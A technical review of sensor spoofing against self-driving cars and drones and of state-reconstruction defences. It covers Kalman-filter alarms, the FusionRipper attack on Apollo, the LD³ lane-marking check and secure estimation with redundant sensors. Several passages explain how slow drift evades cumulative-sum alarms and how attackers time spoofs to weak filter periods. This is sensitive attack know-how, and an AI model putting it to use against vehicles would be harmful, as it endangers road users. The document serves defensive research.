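# State estimation and reconstruction as a defence against sensor spoofing in vehicles with learned controllers

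## How false sensor readings reach a learned controller

Sensor spoofing is an attack in which someone feeds a sensor a false physical signal, such as a counterfeit satellite transmission, so that the sensor reports a false reading. Vehicles that steer themselves are vulnerable because their commands depend on their state, which is the set of quantities that describe a vehicle's motion at an instant, such as position, velocity and orientation. No single sensor measures all of these, so the vehicle calculates a state estimate from several sensors, and a controller turns that estimate into steering, throttle or rotor commands. A false reading can therefore send a vehicle off course even when the controller responds correctly to the estimate it receives.

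State reconstruction defences counter sensor spoofing by estimating the vehicle's true state from the remaining sensors, a model of the vehicle or its recent history, rather than from the spoofed readings. Researchers built many of them for conventional controllers, which use formulas written by an engineer. A learned controller, usually a neural network, is trained on data to map a state or image to a command. Whether a defence built for a conventional controller also protects a learned one depends mostly on where the false reading enters the control cycle and how strongly the controller reacts to it.

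### GPS interference in aviation and shipping

Most of what officials know about real-world spoofing comes from aircraft and ships. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), listed 43 flight information regions (blocks of airspace) with interference in the seven days to 25 November 2026, and 49 in the previous thirty days. These counts include both spoofing and jamming. Jamming drowns the satellite signal in noise and leaves the receiver with no position.

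The airlines' association IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, but a lost signal points to jamming more than to spoofing. IATA's earlier slides, *GPS Signal Interference* (2025), list 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing from January 2023 to September 2024. At sea, gCaptain reported an official count of more than 600 disruptions of satellite navigation in 24 hours across the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf of Oman and the Persian Gulf. These figures don't measure how often a false signal reaches a delivery drone or a driverless car.

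This failure already occurs in airliners. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes how a false position can set off a plane's ground-proximity warning at a safe altitude. The warning system computes correctly, but from a wrong position. Pilots can silence the warning and navigate by radio beacons, but a vehicle without a pilot needs an automatic substitute for that judgement. Receivers won't provide that substitute soon. In *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*, a presentation for the UN's civil aviation agency ICAO, Alnadaf (2026) warns that a receiver may not detect spoofing, and schedules onboard detection for 2027 to 2029 and authentication of the satellite signals for 2030 onward.

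### One control cycle

*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of spoofing attacks from 71 papers, divides a vehicle's operating cycle into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a state estimate, planning picks the next stretch of path, and control issues the command. The vehicle then moves, its sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats many times a second. An attacker who can reach only the sensors can still influence all three stages and, through them, the vehicle's movement.

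GPS supplies absolute position, as well as velocity and time, typically a few times a second. It doesn't drift, because each reading is a fresh measurement against the satellites. But civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so an attacker can transmit a stronger imitation. Once the receiver locks onto it, the attacker shifts the apparent distances to the satellites. Xu and colleagues cite a demonstration against road vehicles with a pen-sized transmitter that cost $223.

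The inertial measurement unit (IMU) combines a gyroscope, which measures rate of turn, with an accelerometer. It delivers hundreds of readings a second and needs no outside signal, which makes it the natural check on GPS. However, it gives position only by adding up accelerations twice, so a small constant error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time. An accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position 2.5 metres off after ten seconds and 90 metres off after a minute. Sound waves can also disturb the sensor, and Xu and colleagues list attacks that use sound to destabilise a drone until it comes down.

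A vehicle uses camera images to identify lanes, signs and obstacles, and to estimate its own speed from the shift between successive images. Stickers and projected light can falsify both results. False readings from one sensor can also affect another. For example, false IMU readings can trigger a camera's motion compensation when nothing is moving, which blurs the image and causes the software to misclassify what is in it.

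### Prediction, correction and the alarm

The standard way to combine these sensors is the extended Kalman filter (EKF). It predicts the state with a model of the vehicle's motion, then corrects the prediction with the readings, each weighted by its uncertainty. The prediction for time step $k$ is

$$\hat{x}_{k|k-1} = f(\hat{x}_{k-1|k-1}, u_{k-1}), \qquad P_{k|k-1} = F P_{k-1|k-1} F^{\top} + Q$$

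Here $\hat{x}$ is the state estimate. The subscript $k|k-1$ means "for step $k$, using readings up to step $k-1$". The function $f$ is the motion model and $u$ the command. $P$ is the covariance matrix of the estimate, a record of how uncertain each quantity is and how the uncertainties go together. $F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state (the filter is "extended" because it replaces a curved model with this local straight-line version), $F^{\top}$ is its transpose, and $Q$ is the uncertainty that the model adds at each step. When the readings $y_k$ arrive, the filter computes

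$$r_k = y_k - g(\hat{x}_{k|k-1}), \qquad S_k = G P_{k|k-1} G^{\top} + R, \qquad K_k = P_{k|k-1} G^{\top} S_k^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_{k|k} = \hat{x}_{k|k-1} + K_k r_k, \qquad P_{k|k} = (I - K_k G) P_{k|k-1}$$

The function $g$ gives the sensor readings expected if the prediction is right, and $G$ is its matrix of derivatives. The difference $r_k$ is the residual. $R$ is the covariance of the sensor noise, $S_k$ the expected covariance of the residual, $I$ the identity matrix, and $K_k$ the gain, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the readings.

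For example, a filter for one coordinate predicts 100 metres with a variance of 1, and GPS reports 103 metres with a variance of 4. The gain is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so the new estimate is 100.6 metres. If an attacker added the 3 metres to the GPS reading, a fifth of that error, 0.6 metres, is now in the state estimate.

The residual also triggers the alarm, usually when $r_k^{\top} S_k^{-1} r_k$, the squared residual in units of its expected spread, exceeds a threshold. For one coordinate and Gaussian noise, a threshold of 6.63 produces a false alarm on 1% of unspoofed readings. In the example the test value is $9/5 = 1.8$, far below the threshold, and the residual would have to reach about 5.8 metres to trigger the alarm. EASA's interference statistics use a cruder test of this kind, which flags a pair of aircraft positions if flying between them would be physically impossible.

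The threshold catches an overt attack, which uses a large error that disturbs the vehicle at once. A jump of 50 metres, for example, gives a test value of 500. A stealthy attack keeps its errors small enough to avoid the alarm, but their effect accumulates because the filter's correction step moves the estimate towards each false reading. If the attacker shifts the false position by another 0.2 metres at every reading and the gain stays at 0.2, the residual settles at an average of only 1 metre ($0.2/0.2$). The alarm rate barely rises above the usual 1%, yet after a hundred readings the estimate is about 19 metres off.

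Engineers use the cumulative-sum test against errors of this kind. It keeps a running total

$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + r_k - b)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_k$ passes a threshold $h$. The allowance $b$ drains the total during normal operation, when residuals average zero. A second total with the sign of $r_k$ reversed covers errors in the other direction. With $b = 0.5$ and $h = 15$ metres, the attack above adds half a metre per reading on average and sets off the alarm after roughly thirty readings, when the estimate is some 5 metres off.

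An attacker who knows $b$ can slow down. At 0.1 metres per reading, the average residual equals the allowance and the total has no upward trend, so the attack can go on much longer before chance variation trips the alarm. The test therefore limits how fast such an attacker can move the estimate. Lowering $b$ tightens that limit but causes more false alarms. Adding sensors to the filter is not enough by itself, because a spoofer can take over even an estimate that fuses GPS with other position sources, as the attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software shows.

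### From state error to command error

Nothing so far depends on the controller. The filter sits upstream, and a neural network that receives a state vector (a short list of numbers for position, speed, heading and so on) takes delivery of the same corrupted estimate as a conventional controller would. How much damage the corruption does is a separate matter, and for this kind of controller there is a simple bound. Write $\pi$ for the controller, $x$ for the true state and $\hat{x}$ for the estimate. If the controller's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of state error, then an estimation error of size $e$ gives

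$$\lVert \pi(\hat{x}) - \pi(x) \rVert \le L \, e$$

Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a lane-keeping network changes the angle of the front wheels by at most 4 degrees for each metre of sideways error. Spoofing that shifts the estimate by half a metre can then change the command by at most 2 degrees. If a defence reconstructs the position to within 10 centimetres, the limit falls to 0.4 degrees. This argument does not require understanding the network. It is the best reason to expect that a reconstruction method tested with a conventional controller will also help a learned one, because the method reduces $e$ whatever $\pi$ is.

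The bound covers only one command, and the effects of commands add up over time. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 metres per second with its wheels 2 degrees off, moves about 65 centimetres sideways in the first second. The network would then steer back, but to the line where the *estimated* offset is zero. The car therefore stays half a metre from where it should be in the lane, and moves further away if the attacker increases the error. If the controller has memory, the effect of past errors can also build up inside it. This happens in the integral term of a PID controller (the common conventional design, which responds to the present error, its running total and its rate of change), and it can happen in a network that carries information from one step to the next.

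The bound gives less protection as $L$ grows, and ordinary training does nothing to keep $L$ small. At 60 degrees per metre, the same half-metre error permits a change of 30 degrees, which is close to the full steering range of many cars, so the bound excludes almost nothing. A large $L$ can result from sensible behaviour, because a network that has learned to swerve around an obstacle must steer left or right, and near the dividing line a few centimetres determine which. For many networks, multiplying together limits on how much each layer amplifies its input gives a safe value of $L$, but this value is often far larger than the network's real sensitivity.

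A value of $L$ measured on the training data is tighter but less trustworthy, because it is known to hold only where it was measured. Spoofing can produce an estimate far outside that region, or one whose parts never occurred together in training, such as a normal position with an impossible speed. Reconstruction can do the same if it combines a rebuilt position with an uncorrected velocity. The network will still output a command for such an estimate, even though its response was never tested during training.

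A better position estimate does not correct the false input to a controller that receives images, because that input consists of many thousands of pixel values with no position estimate in between. The bound still holds formally, with $e$ measured in pixel values, but a sticker can change a few pixels so much that the bound is rarely useful in practice. In *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated attack on the driver-assistance software OpenPilot in which a printed pattern on the vehicle ahead made the following car's speed unstable, with a risk of rear-end collision. Defences for such controllers have to repair the image. Xu and colleagues excluded systems that go straight from sensor data to command from their survey, on the ground that these were mainly an academic matter in 2022.

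### Four separate tasks

Papers on spoofing defences often use "detection" or "recovery" to mean quite different things. When a drone's GPS position suddenly disagrees with its IMU-based prediction, attack detection means raising an alarm about the disagreement. The residual tests above do only this.

Attack diagnosis means identifying which sensor is giving false readings, and the residual alone isn't enough to do this. Many drones use IMU readings in the prediction step in place of the command $u$, so a spoofed IMU produces a large residual on the GPS reading even though the GPS reading is correct. A gust of wind can briefly produce a similar residual. Diagnosis therefore needs further evidence, either from additional sensors or from a model of how the drone responds to its rotors. A mathematical condition called sparse observability determines how many sensors are enough.

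Once the drone's software has identified GPS as the source of the false readings, state reconstruction has to supply the missing position. One method, roll-forward, starts from an earlier trusted state and predicts the current one using a model of the vehicle and the commands given since. The drone must then continue its mission, hover or land using an estimate that is usually less accurate than the one it had before the attack. A learned controller may never have encountered errors of that size in training, so even an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a safe landing. A test that measures only reconstruction error does not check whether the controller can fly the drone safely on that estimate.

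### A field test with real spoofed signals

Most experiments in this field add false numbers to a sensor log, but Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024), in *GPS-IDS*, transmitted counterfeit GPS signals to a moving vehicle. The vehicle was a one-tenth-scale rover that weighed 2.5 kilograms and drove at about 1 metre per second around a path of seven waypoints. It ran the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, with a PID controller and an EKF that combined GPS and inertial readings. A Raspberry Pi and a small radio transmitter sent the counterfeit signals at low power, so they reached less than 3 metres. In each of 65 attack rounds, the rover drove normally for 10 seconds and then received spoofed signals for 300 seconds.

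The false GPS position affected steering through the cross-track error, the rover's distance from its desired path. The rover's software calculates the direction to the next waypoint from its GPS position, compares this with its current heading, and derives the cross-track error, which the PID controller steers to reduce. In the round that Abrar and colleagues plot, the recorded position left the circular path and the cross-track error rose above 740 metres. Recorded speed, normally between 0 and 2.5 metres per second, reached 80. A toy-truck chassis cannot move that fast, so this figure almost certainly reflects the corrupted estimate rather than the rover's actual speed. The controller could not correct the supposed error, and the heading stopped changing. The rover lost its satellite locks and stood still because of the disagreement in the EKF, while the operators' map showed it travelling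 towards the attacker's chosen location.

The standstill may be partly due to a failsafe, which acts when the filter's variances for any two sensors stay above a threshold for one second. In the session that recorded the transition from normal driving to attack, the EKF raised its alarm 23 seconds after the spoofing began. Abrar and colleagues trained several classifiers on 14 quantities from the rover's navigation, motion and control, and the best, a small neural network, took 10 seconds to detect the attack. They note that the counterfeit signal takes 4 to 7 seconds to displace the real one, which accounts for part of the delay.

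The 13-second difference matters for reconstruction because a roll-forward has to start from a state that predates the attack, so it must reach back at least as far as the delay. With the accelerometer error used earlier and no other sensor to help, the rebuilt position would be 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and about 13 metres off after 23.

The timing comes from one short session, logged once a second, and the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the same attack on the same rover. Abrar and colleagues call the attack stealthy because they added noise to the counterfeit signal. As this report uses the terms, it was overt, because it caused an error of hundreds of metres. The filter still took 23 seconds to detect it. Their method also only detects the attack, and does not reconstruct the rover's position or drive it home.

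This rover's controller was conventional, so its response does not show how a neural network would have responded. The estimate would have been corrupted in the same way with a learned controller, because the corruption happened before any controller was involved. A network trained on this rover's normal driving would have received a speed more than thirty times the highest in its training data, and a bound measured on that data would not have covered the network's resulting command.

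## GPS spoofing against Apollo's combined position estimate

The rover in the field test got its absolute position only from GPS. A car that also locates itself with a laser scanner should be harder to spoof. If the scanner keeps the position estimate accurate whenever the GPS reading drifts, ordinary sensor fusion is already a defence against spoofing. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on Apollo, the Baidu software behind a self-driving taxi service in China.

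### How Apollo calculates its position

Apollo uses a GPS receiver, an IMU and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software matches each LiDAR scan against a detailed map recorded in advance, and the best match gives a position independent of GPS. An error-state Kalman filter combines data from the three sensors, estimating the error in the position calculated from IMU readings instead of the position itself. The filter uses IMU readings to update its prediction 200 times a second, and corrects that prediction with LiDAR positions five times a second and GPS positions once a second. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion*, by the Apollo team (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), reports errors of 5 to 10 centimetres and a test set of more than 60 kilometres of city driving.

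The filter applies the squared-residual test described earlier to each GPS or LiDAR position before using it. If a reading fails, the filter discards it or uses only part of it. A single GPS position that is far off therefore does little damage, and five LiDAR corrections follow before the next GPS reading arrives.

Apollo uses its perception software to detect obstacles, but relies only on this position estimate to determine whether the car is in its lane. The steering controller keeps the estimated position centred in the lane, so a sideways error in the estimate moves the car the same distance to the opposite side.

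### How a false reading gets through the gate

Both the gate and the gain depend on how uncertain the filter's own estimate is. For one coordinate, with estimate variance $P$ and sensor variance $R$,

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \text{gate} = 3\sqrt{P+R}$$

if the filter rejects residuals of more than three standard deviations. With the variances from the earlier example, 1 square metre for the estimate and 4 for GPS, the gain is again 0.2. The gate is about 6.7 metres wide, so the filter rejects a false jump of 10 metres and the estimate stays where it was.

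If the estimate variance rises to 12, perhaps because the LiDAR has matched the map poorly for a while, the gain becomes $12/16 = 0.75$ and the gate widens to 12 metres. The same 10-metre jump now passes the gate and moves the estimate by 7.5 metres, although the GPS signal is unchanged.

The correction also cuts the estimate variance from 12 to 3, because the calculation treats the false reading as genuine. Suppose the LiDAR then recovers and reports the correct position with a variance of 1. The gate is now $3\sqrt{3+1} = 6$ metres wide, so the filter rejects the correct reading, which lies 7.5 metres from the estimate.

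A tighter gate does not remove the problem. A gate of two standard deviations, roughly what many filters use, would reject the 10-metre jump but accept a 7-metre one, which would move the estimate by 5.25 metres and shut out the LiDAR in the same way. Apollo's normal errors are far smaller than the distances in this example, but its filter has the same weakness.

### What FusionRipper achieved

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, first tested how far GPS spoofing could shift the position estimate from Apollo's filter. They took a four-minute drive that the Apollo team had recorded in Sunnyvale, California, and searched exhaustively for the most damaging series of ten false GPS readings starting from each point in it. In 76% of these ten-second windows, fusion kept even the worst series from shifting the estimate by 0.895 metres, the smallest error that would take a car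 off a local road. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 7.6 centimetres.

In 14% of the windows, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres. The error grew exponentially, and the logs recorded the filter discarding LiDAR positions as outliers, as in the worked example. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They compared four possible causes, and the effect was most strongly associated with two: high uncertainty in the filter's estimate at the start of the window, and high uncertainty reported by the LiDAR matching during it. The filter follows the false GPS when its own estimate and the LiDAR positions are both uncertain. The evidence is a correlation within one short drive, but it agrees with the filter's equations.

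They built the FusionRipper attack on this finding. It assumes an attacker who drives behind the car and can track its position. The attacker can't see or control the filter's uncertainty, and so has to wait for a weak period. As a rough calculation, if each ten-second window had an independent 14% chance of being vulnerable, two minutes would contain at least one such window about 84% of the time.

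The test data were six recordings of real driving: the Apollo drive, and three local and two highway drives from the public KAIST Complex Urban dataset. An attack counted as successful when the estimate's sideways error reached a distance set for each type of road.

| Outcome | Local road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaves the road | 0.895 m | 1.945 m |
| Car enters the oncoming lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m |

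The success rate is the share of starting moments in a recording from which the attack reached the distance needed to leave the road or enter the oncoming lane. Given two minutes, the attack had a success rate of at least 97% for leaving the road and about 91% for entering the oncoming lane in every recording, and successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. Random false positions, tried on the Apollo drive, succeeded in only 3.7% of cases for leaving the road and 0.2% for entering the oncoming lane.

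Those rates use the attack settings that worked best on each recording, which an attacker would not know beforehand. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings using four of the KAIST drives and tested them on the fifth, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. These lower rates are a fairer estimate of the danger, but they are still very high.

Other choices made the attack harder. The KAIST data lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR matching needs, so the researchers substituted the true position for the LiDAR estimate and gave it a typical uncertainty. They also picked the local drives on which the filter's uncertainty was lowest. The attack still succeeded, which suggests that a more accurate LiDAR position is not enough if the filter gives it only ordinary weight. The attack also succeeded in every case against two other fusion programs, written for general robotics, but these were already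 inaccurate without spoofing, and even random spoofing pushed the car off the road more than 95% of the time.

### The controller in these tests

Most of these results measure the estimate alone. To include steering, Shen and colleagues ran Apollo's controller on the Sunnyvale recording and calculated how each steering correction would have changed the LiDAR and IMU readings. The success rates were 97.0% and 93.9%, close to the 98.0% and 97.0% for the filter alone. In a driving simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. They did not spoof a real car, and they could not say whether the unpublished software of companies such as Waymo has the same weakness. The experiments used Apollo versions 2.5 and 5.0.

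A Kalman filter estimated the car's position, and a linear-quadratic regulator calculated the steering command by weighing position error against steering effort. Nothing between the sensors and the steering wheel was learned. Apollo uses neural networks to detect other road users, but these don't correct the car's own position.

A learned controller that received the same estimate would steer towards the same false lane centre, and better training would make it follow that false centre more exactly. The spoofed GPS reading would not affect a network that steers directly from camera images, because it locates the lane in the images and never uses GPS.

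### Checking the estimate against lane markings

That difference suggests a defence. A camera can measure a car's distance from the lane lines on either side, but Apollo used this measurement only to calibrate its cameras. Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that adding lane position to the filter as a fourth source would leave the filter open to the same take-over. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) presented a defence named LD³, which keeps lane position outside the filter as an independent check.

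A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image and describes each as a curve. The car's offset from the lane centre is $w/2 - d$, where $w$ is the lane width and $d$ is the distance from the car to the left line. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.45 metres from the left line is 0.3 metres left of centre. LD³ uses whichever line is nearer and takes $w$ from the map, because cameras often miss or misplace one of the lines where lanes split or merge. It also gets a second value for the offset by looking up the fused position on the map.

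The two offsets should agree. LD³ feeds the size of their disagreement into the cumulative-sum test described earlier. With an allowance $b$ of 0.6 metres and an alarm threshold of 0.1, a single disagreement above 0.7 metres sets off the alarm, as does a short run of disagreements slightly above 0.6. In normal driving the disagreement stayed under 0.6 metres. The check uses the fused position rather than raw GPS readings because GPS alone is noisy enough to cause false alarms.

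Shen and colleagues tested LD³ on 562 attacks replayed on four KAIST recordings, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways, some of them with snow on the road. It detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The researchers had chosen $b$ and the threshold because they performed well on these same recordings, so the perfect score is partly due to tuning. A separate 25-kilometre drive at night, with attack errors copied from the Sunnyvale recording, gave the same result on 98 attacked and 98 normal stretches.

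The replays probably make detection look earlier than it would be on the road. The recorded car drove normally, so the researchers had to calculate what its camera would have seen under attack. They shifted the camera's offset by the attack error in the opposite direction, but the fused offset seems to have kept the error as well, which doubles the disagreement. In a moving car, the fused offset differs from the true offset only by the error of the estimate, however the car steers. The alarm would then come at an error of about 0.7 metres, compared with 0.36 metres in the plotted replay, but still before the 1.3 metres that the researchers set as the attacker's goal on local roads.

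SAVIOR, an earlier detector for drones and small rovers, predicts the vehicle's position from its commands and a model of its motion. A version adapted for comparison did little better than guessing on these roads. Its model, which treats the car as a bicycle with no tyre slip, was wrong by an average of 1.076 metres within one second on a recording with many bends. Any defence that relies on a motion model to keep a road car in its lane has to deal with errors of this size.

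### Stopping in the lane

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over after an alarm. LD³ therefore brakes at 4 metres per second squared and tries to stop in its own lane. Stopping from the tests' average highway speed of 27.3 metres per second takes about seven seconds and 93 metres, and the car needs a usable estimate of its sideways position until it stops.

LD³ reconstructs that position with a small Kalman filter for the lane offset alone, which combines the camera's value with the fused one. It can't rely on the uncertainty that each source reports, since an attacker may influence it. Instead it penalises the source that has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. The variance assigned to the fused position is

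$$R^{\text{fused}} = \lambda \sqrt{\frac{s^{\text{fused}}}{s^{\text{camera}}}} + (1-\lambda)\,P^{\text{fused}}$$

where $s$ is the sum of a source's absolute offsets over a recent window, $P$ the uncertainty it reports, and $\lambda$ a weight between 0 and 1. The camera's variance has the ratio the other way up. If the offsets add up to 4 metres for the fused position and 1 metre for the camera, the square roots are 2 and 0.5, and the filter moves much closer to the camera's value.

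In the replays, when the car braked but kept steering by the false position, more than 75% of attacks on one highway recording still reached the attacker's goal of 1.9 metres, even though the alarm had worked every time. None did when the car used the reconstructed offset. In four highway cases the car briefly deviated by more than 0.7 metres, enough to touch a lane line, but it stopped inside the lane in all four.

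Shen and colleagues ran four road scenarios ten times each in a simulator, with Apollo steering the car and a second neural network finding the lane lines. With the defence, the largest deviation averaged between 0.43 and 0.69 metres, and the car always stopped in its lane. Without a defence, it fell off the road in two scenarios and hit a tree, barrier or lane divider in the others.

They then used another open-source driving system, Autoware, to drive a full-size test chassis along a marked lane in a car park. Over three runs at each speed, the largest deviation averaged 0.27 metres at 2 metres per second and 0.36 metres at 4 metres per second, and the chassis stopped within 10 centimetres of the centre. Without LD³ it drifted more than 2 metres before the team pressed the emergency button. In both tests the researchers added the errors directly to the position output, so neither involved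 a spoofed receiver. Autoware's detector could not express lane lines in road coordinates, so the chassis took them from the map and its own unaltered position, which means this test covered the stopping method but not the camera.

The penalty rule may fail against a slow attack. The night drive, simulator and chassis tests all used the same fast attack, which reached an error of 2 metres in ten seconds. The estimate moved away from the lane centre before the steering could correct it, so the spoofed source appeared to be the extreme one. A slow attack would give the controller time to keep the estimate centred while the real car moved sideways. The unspoofed camera would then show the larger offset and receive the penalty.

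All these experiments used conventional steering and speed control, and only the lane detectors were neural networks. The alarm should also work with a learned controller, since it compares two positions and doesn't use the command. It is less certain that the stopping phase would work. Apollo's usual planning software became unstable on the less accurate reconstructed position, and Shen and colleagues had to replace its planned path with the lane's centre line. A learned controller trained on centimetre-accurate positions could react just as badly.

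### Missing markings and attacks on the camera

LD³ switches itself off where the map shows no lane markings, mainly at junctions. This rarely helps FusionRipper, because the attacker can't choose where the filter becomes vulnerable. Of 1,813 attack starting points, 15 (0.8%) led to a success on an unmarked stretch. The figure would be higher for an attacker who could predict when the filter is vulnerable. The map also records only where markings should be, not whether snow or wear has since hidden them.

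Attacking only the camera achieves less. Until the alarm goes off, the car steers by the fused position alone, so a misleading pattern on the road can't move it sideways, but it can set off the alarm and force a stop. Shen and colleagues simulated this with errors from 40 earlier attacks in which a printed patch on the road had distorted the detected lane lines. The car deviated by 8 centimetres on average and never touched a line, but a needless stop on a highway is still dangerous.

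The LD³ paper excludes simultaneous attacks on GPS and camera from its threat model. If both sources gave the same false offset, LD³ would find no disagreement and raise no alarm. The paper argues that nobody has shown such an attack and that it would be hard to time, because the attacker must place a pattern on the road before knowing where the position estimate will become vulnerable. This is reasonable for FusionRipper, but it depends on the limits of known attacks rather than on any property of the defence.

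An attacker who knows LD³'s settings could also keep the attack just below the alarm threshold. Shen and colleagues calculate a maximum deviation of 0.7 metres if the lane detector is exact, and up to 1.29 metres if the attack coincides with one of the detector's rare large errors. They count the defence as successful because the deviation stays under 1.3 metres. But the 2020 limit for narrow local roads was 0.895 metres, so the worst case would put the car over the edge of such a road. Lane lines also don't show how far along the road the car is, so a false position further ahead in the same lane would pass the check.

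### Whether IMU readings are private

Drones have no lane markings to check GPS against, so many compare it with the IMU-based prediction instead. These checks assume that an attacker outside the vehicle doesn't know the IMU's measurements, and so can't produce false positions that agree with those measurements.

Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, dispute that assumption. They consider an attacker who has fixed a small device to the vehicle. Because the device moves with the vehicle, its IMU measures nearly the same motion, and the attacker can use those readings to keep the false positions plausible. They tested this with two flight controllers running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, one as the target and one as the attached device. The target's alarm threshold was a test ratio of 1, but the ratio stayed below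 0.5 even with a large false displacement.

Jung and Yoon tested the check alone, measuring the effect of false GPS values on the estimate and the alarm but not on a flight. National rules forbid transmitting false GPS signals, so they sent the values over a telemetry radio link, and a real receiver might have reacted differently. The autopilot contained no learned controller.

The need to attach a device limits the threat. A distant spoofer still has to guess the vehicle's motion, so an IMU check remains useful against that attacker. The IMU readings also stay correct during the attack, so a defence could still reconstruct the position from them if something else detected the spoofing in time. For a car, lane markings could do this, because a false sideways position would disagree with the lines on the road even if the attacker knew the car's motion. A drone would need another position measurement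 that the attacker can't match.

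## What redundant sensors can guarantee

In secure state reconstruction, a vehicle has $p$ sensors, an attacker spoofs at most $s$ of them, and the software must calculate the vehicle's true state without knowing which ones were spoofed. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when this is possible, and exactly how many extra measurements it requires, for a vehicle whose motion follows linear equations and whose sensors have no noise. Real sensors are noisy and many vehicles have too few of them, so later work often aims only for a command that is safe in each of several possible states.

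### The model and the search

The vehicle moves, and its sensors respond, according to

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + \phi_k$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state $x_k$ changes by itself and in response to the command $u_k$. Each row of $C$ describes one sensor, so $y_k$ holds $p$ readings. The vector $\phi_k$ holds the amounts the attacker adds to these readings. Its entries are always zero for unspoofed sensors and can be any number for spoofed ones.

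Fawzi and colleagues set no limit on how much an attacker can distort a sensor's readings, because an attacker has no reason to respect the limits that engineers usually assume when designing controllers to withstand wind or wear. They do assume that the set of spoofed sensors stays the same while the software collects its readings, reasoning that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating a state.

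The search uses a short window of recent readings, with at least as many time steps as the state has components. For sensor $i$, with row $c_i$ in $C$, the readings in the window satisfy

$$Y_i = O_i x_0 + E_i$$

Here $x_0$ is the state at the start of the window, $Y_i$ holds the sensor's readings minus the known effect of the commands, and $E_i$ holds the attacker's additions. The rows of the matrix $O_i$ are $c_i$, $c_i A$, $c_i A^2$ and so on, one for each time step. Multiplying a row by $x_0$ gives the reading expected at that step without commands. If the sensor is not spoofed, $O_i x_0$ equals $Y_i$.

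At least $p-s$ sensors are unspoofed, so the software tries every subset of $p-s$ sensors and looks for a starting state that fits all the readings in that subset. Each state it finds is plausible, because it explains all the recorded readings if the sensors left out are the spoofed ones. The software then uses the model and the recorded commands to calculate the present state from each plausible starting state. The true state is always among the results, since at least one subset contains only unspoofed sensors.

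### How many sensors are enough

A system is $r$-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after any $r$ sensors are removed. Some papers, including *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), give the number of sensors kept instead.

If the system is $s$-sparse observable, the list of plausible states is finite. Any $p-s$ sensors determine the state, so each subset of that size gives at most one plausible state, and there are finitely many subsets. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) also proves the converse: if some subset of $p-s$ sensors can't determine the state, an attack exists that leaves infinitely many plausible states.

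If the system is $2s$-sparse observable, only the true state is plausible:

1. Take any plausible state and the $p-s$ sensors that agree with it.
2. At most $s$ of those sensors are spoofed, so at least $p-2s$ are not.
3. These unspoofed sensors agree with the plausible state and also with the true state.
4. Any $p-2s$ sensors are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

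No algorithm can reliably recover the state with less redundancy. Suppose two different states produce the same readings on some $p-2s$ sensors. When the vehicle is in one of these states, an attacker can make half of the other $2s$ sensors report what they would in the second state, while the remaining half report correctly. The readings then fit both states equally well, because either half could be the spoofed one. Fawzi and colleagues therefore require that any two different states produce different readings on more than $2s$ sensors.

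### A car with three sensors

Consider a car on a straight road whose state is its position and velocity. It measures position by GPS and by a camera that recognises mapped landmarks, and speed from its wheels. With one reading per second,

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Two position readings a second apart also give the velocity, so any two of these sensors determine the state and the car is 1-sparse observable. It isn't 2-sparse observable, because wheel speed alone doesn't determine the car's position. So one spoofed sensor can leave more than one plausible state, but only a finite number.

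Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second and passes the positions 0, 10 and 20 metres. The attacker either adds a constant 5 metres to the GPS position, which then reads 5, 15 and 25, or adds an error that grows by 1 metre per second, so that it reads 0, 11 and 22.

| Sensors assumed unspoofed | Constant GPS offset | GPS drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPS and wheel speed | Car at 25 m | No state fits |
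| Camera and wheel speed | Car at 20 m | Car at 20 m |
| GPS and camera | No state fits | No state fits |

The constant offset leaves two plausible positions, and further readings cannot show which is right while the offset stays constant, because GPS and the wheel sensors both give a speed of 10 metres per second. The drift is detectable because GPS implies a speed of 11 metres per second while the wheel sensors measure 10.

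The spoofing can be detectable only temporarily. If the drift stops at 5 metres, the window soon contains only a constant offset, and the false position becomes plausible again. The software should therefore keep excluding a sensor after detecting that it has been spoofed, as Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*.

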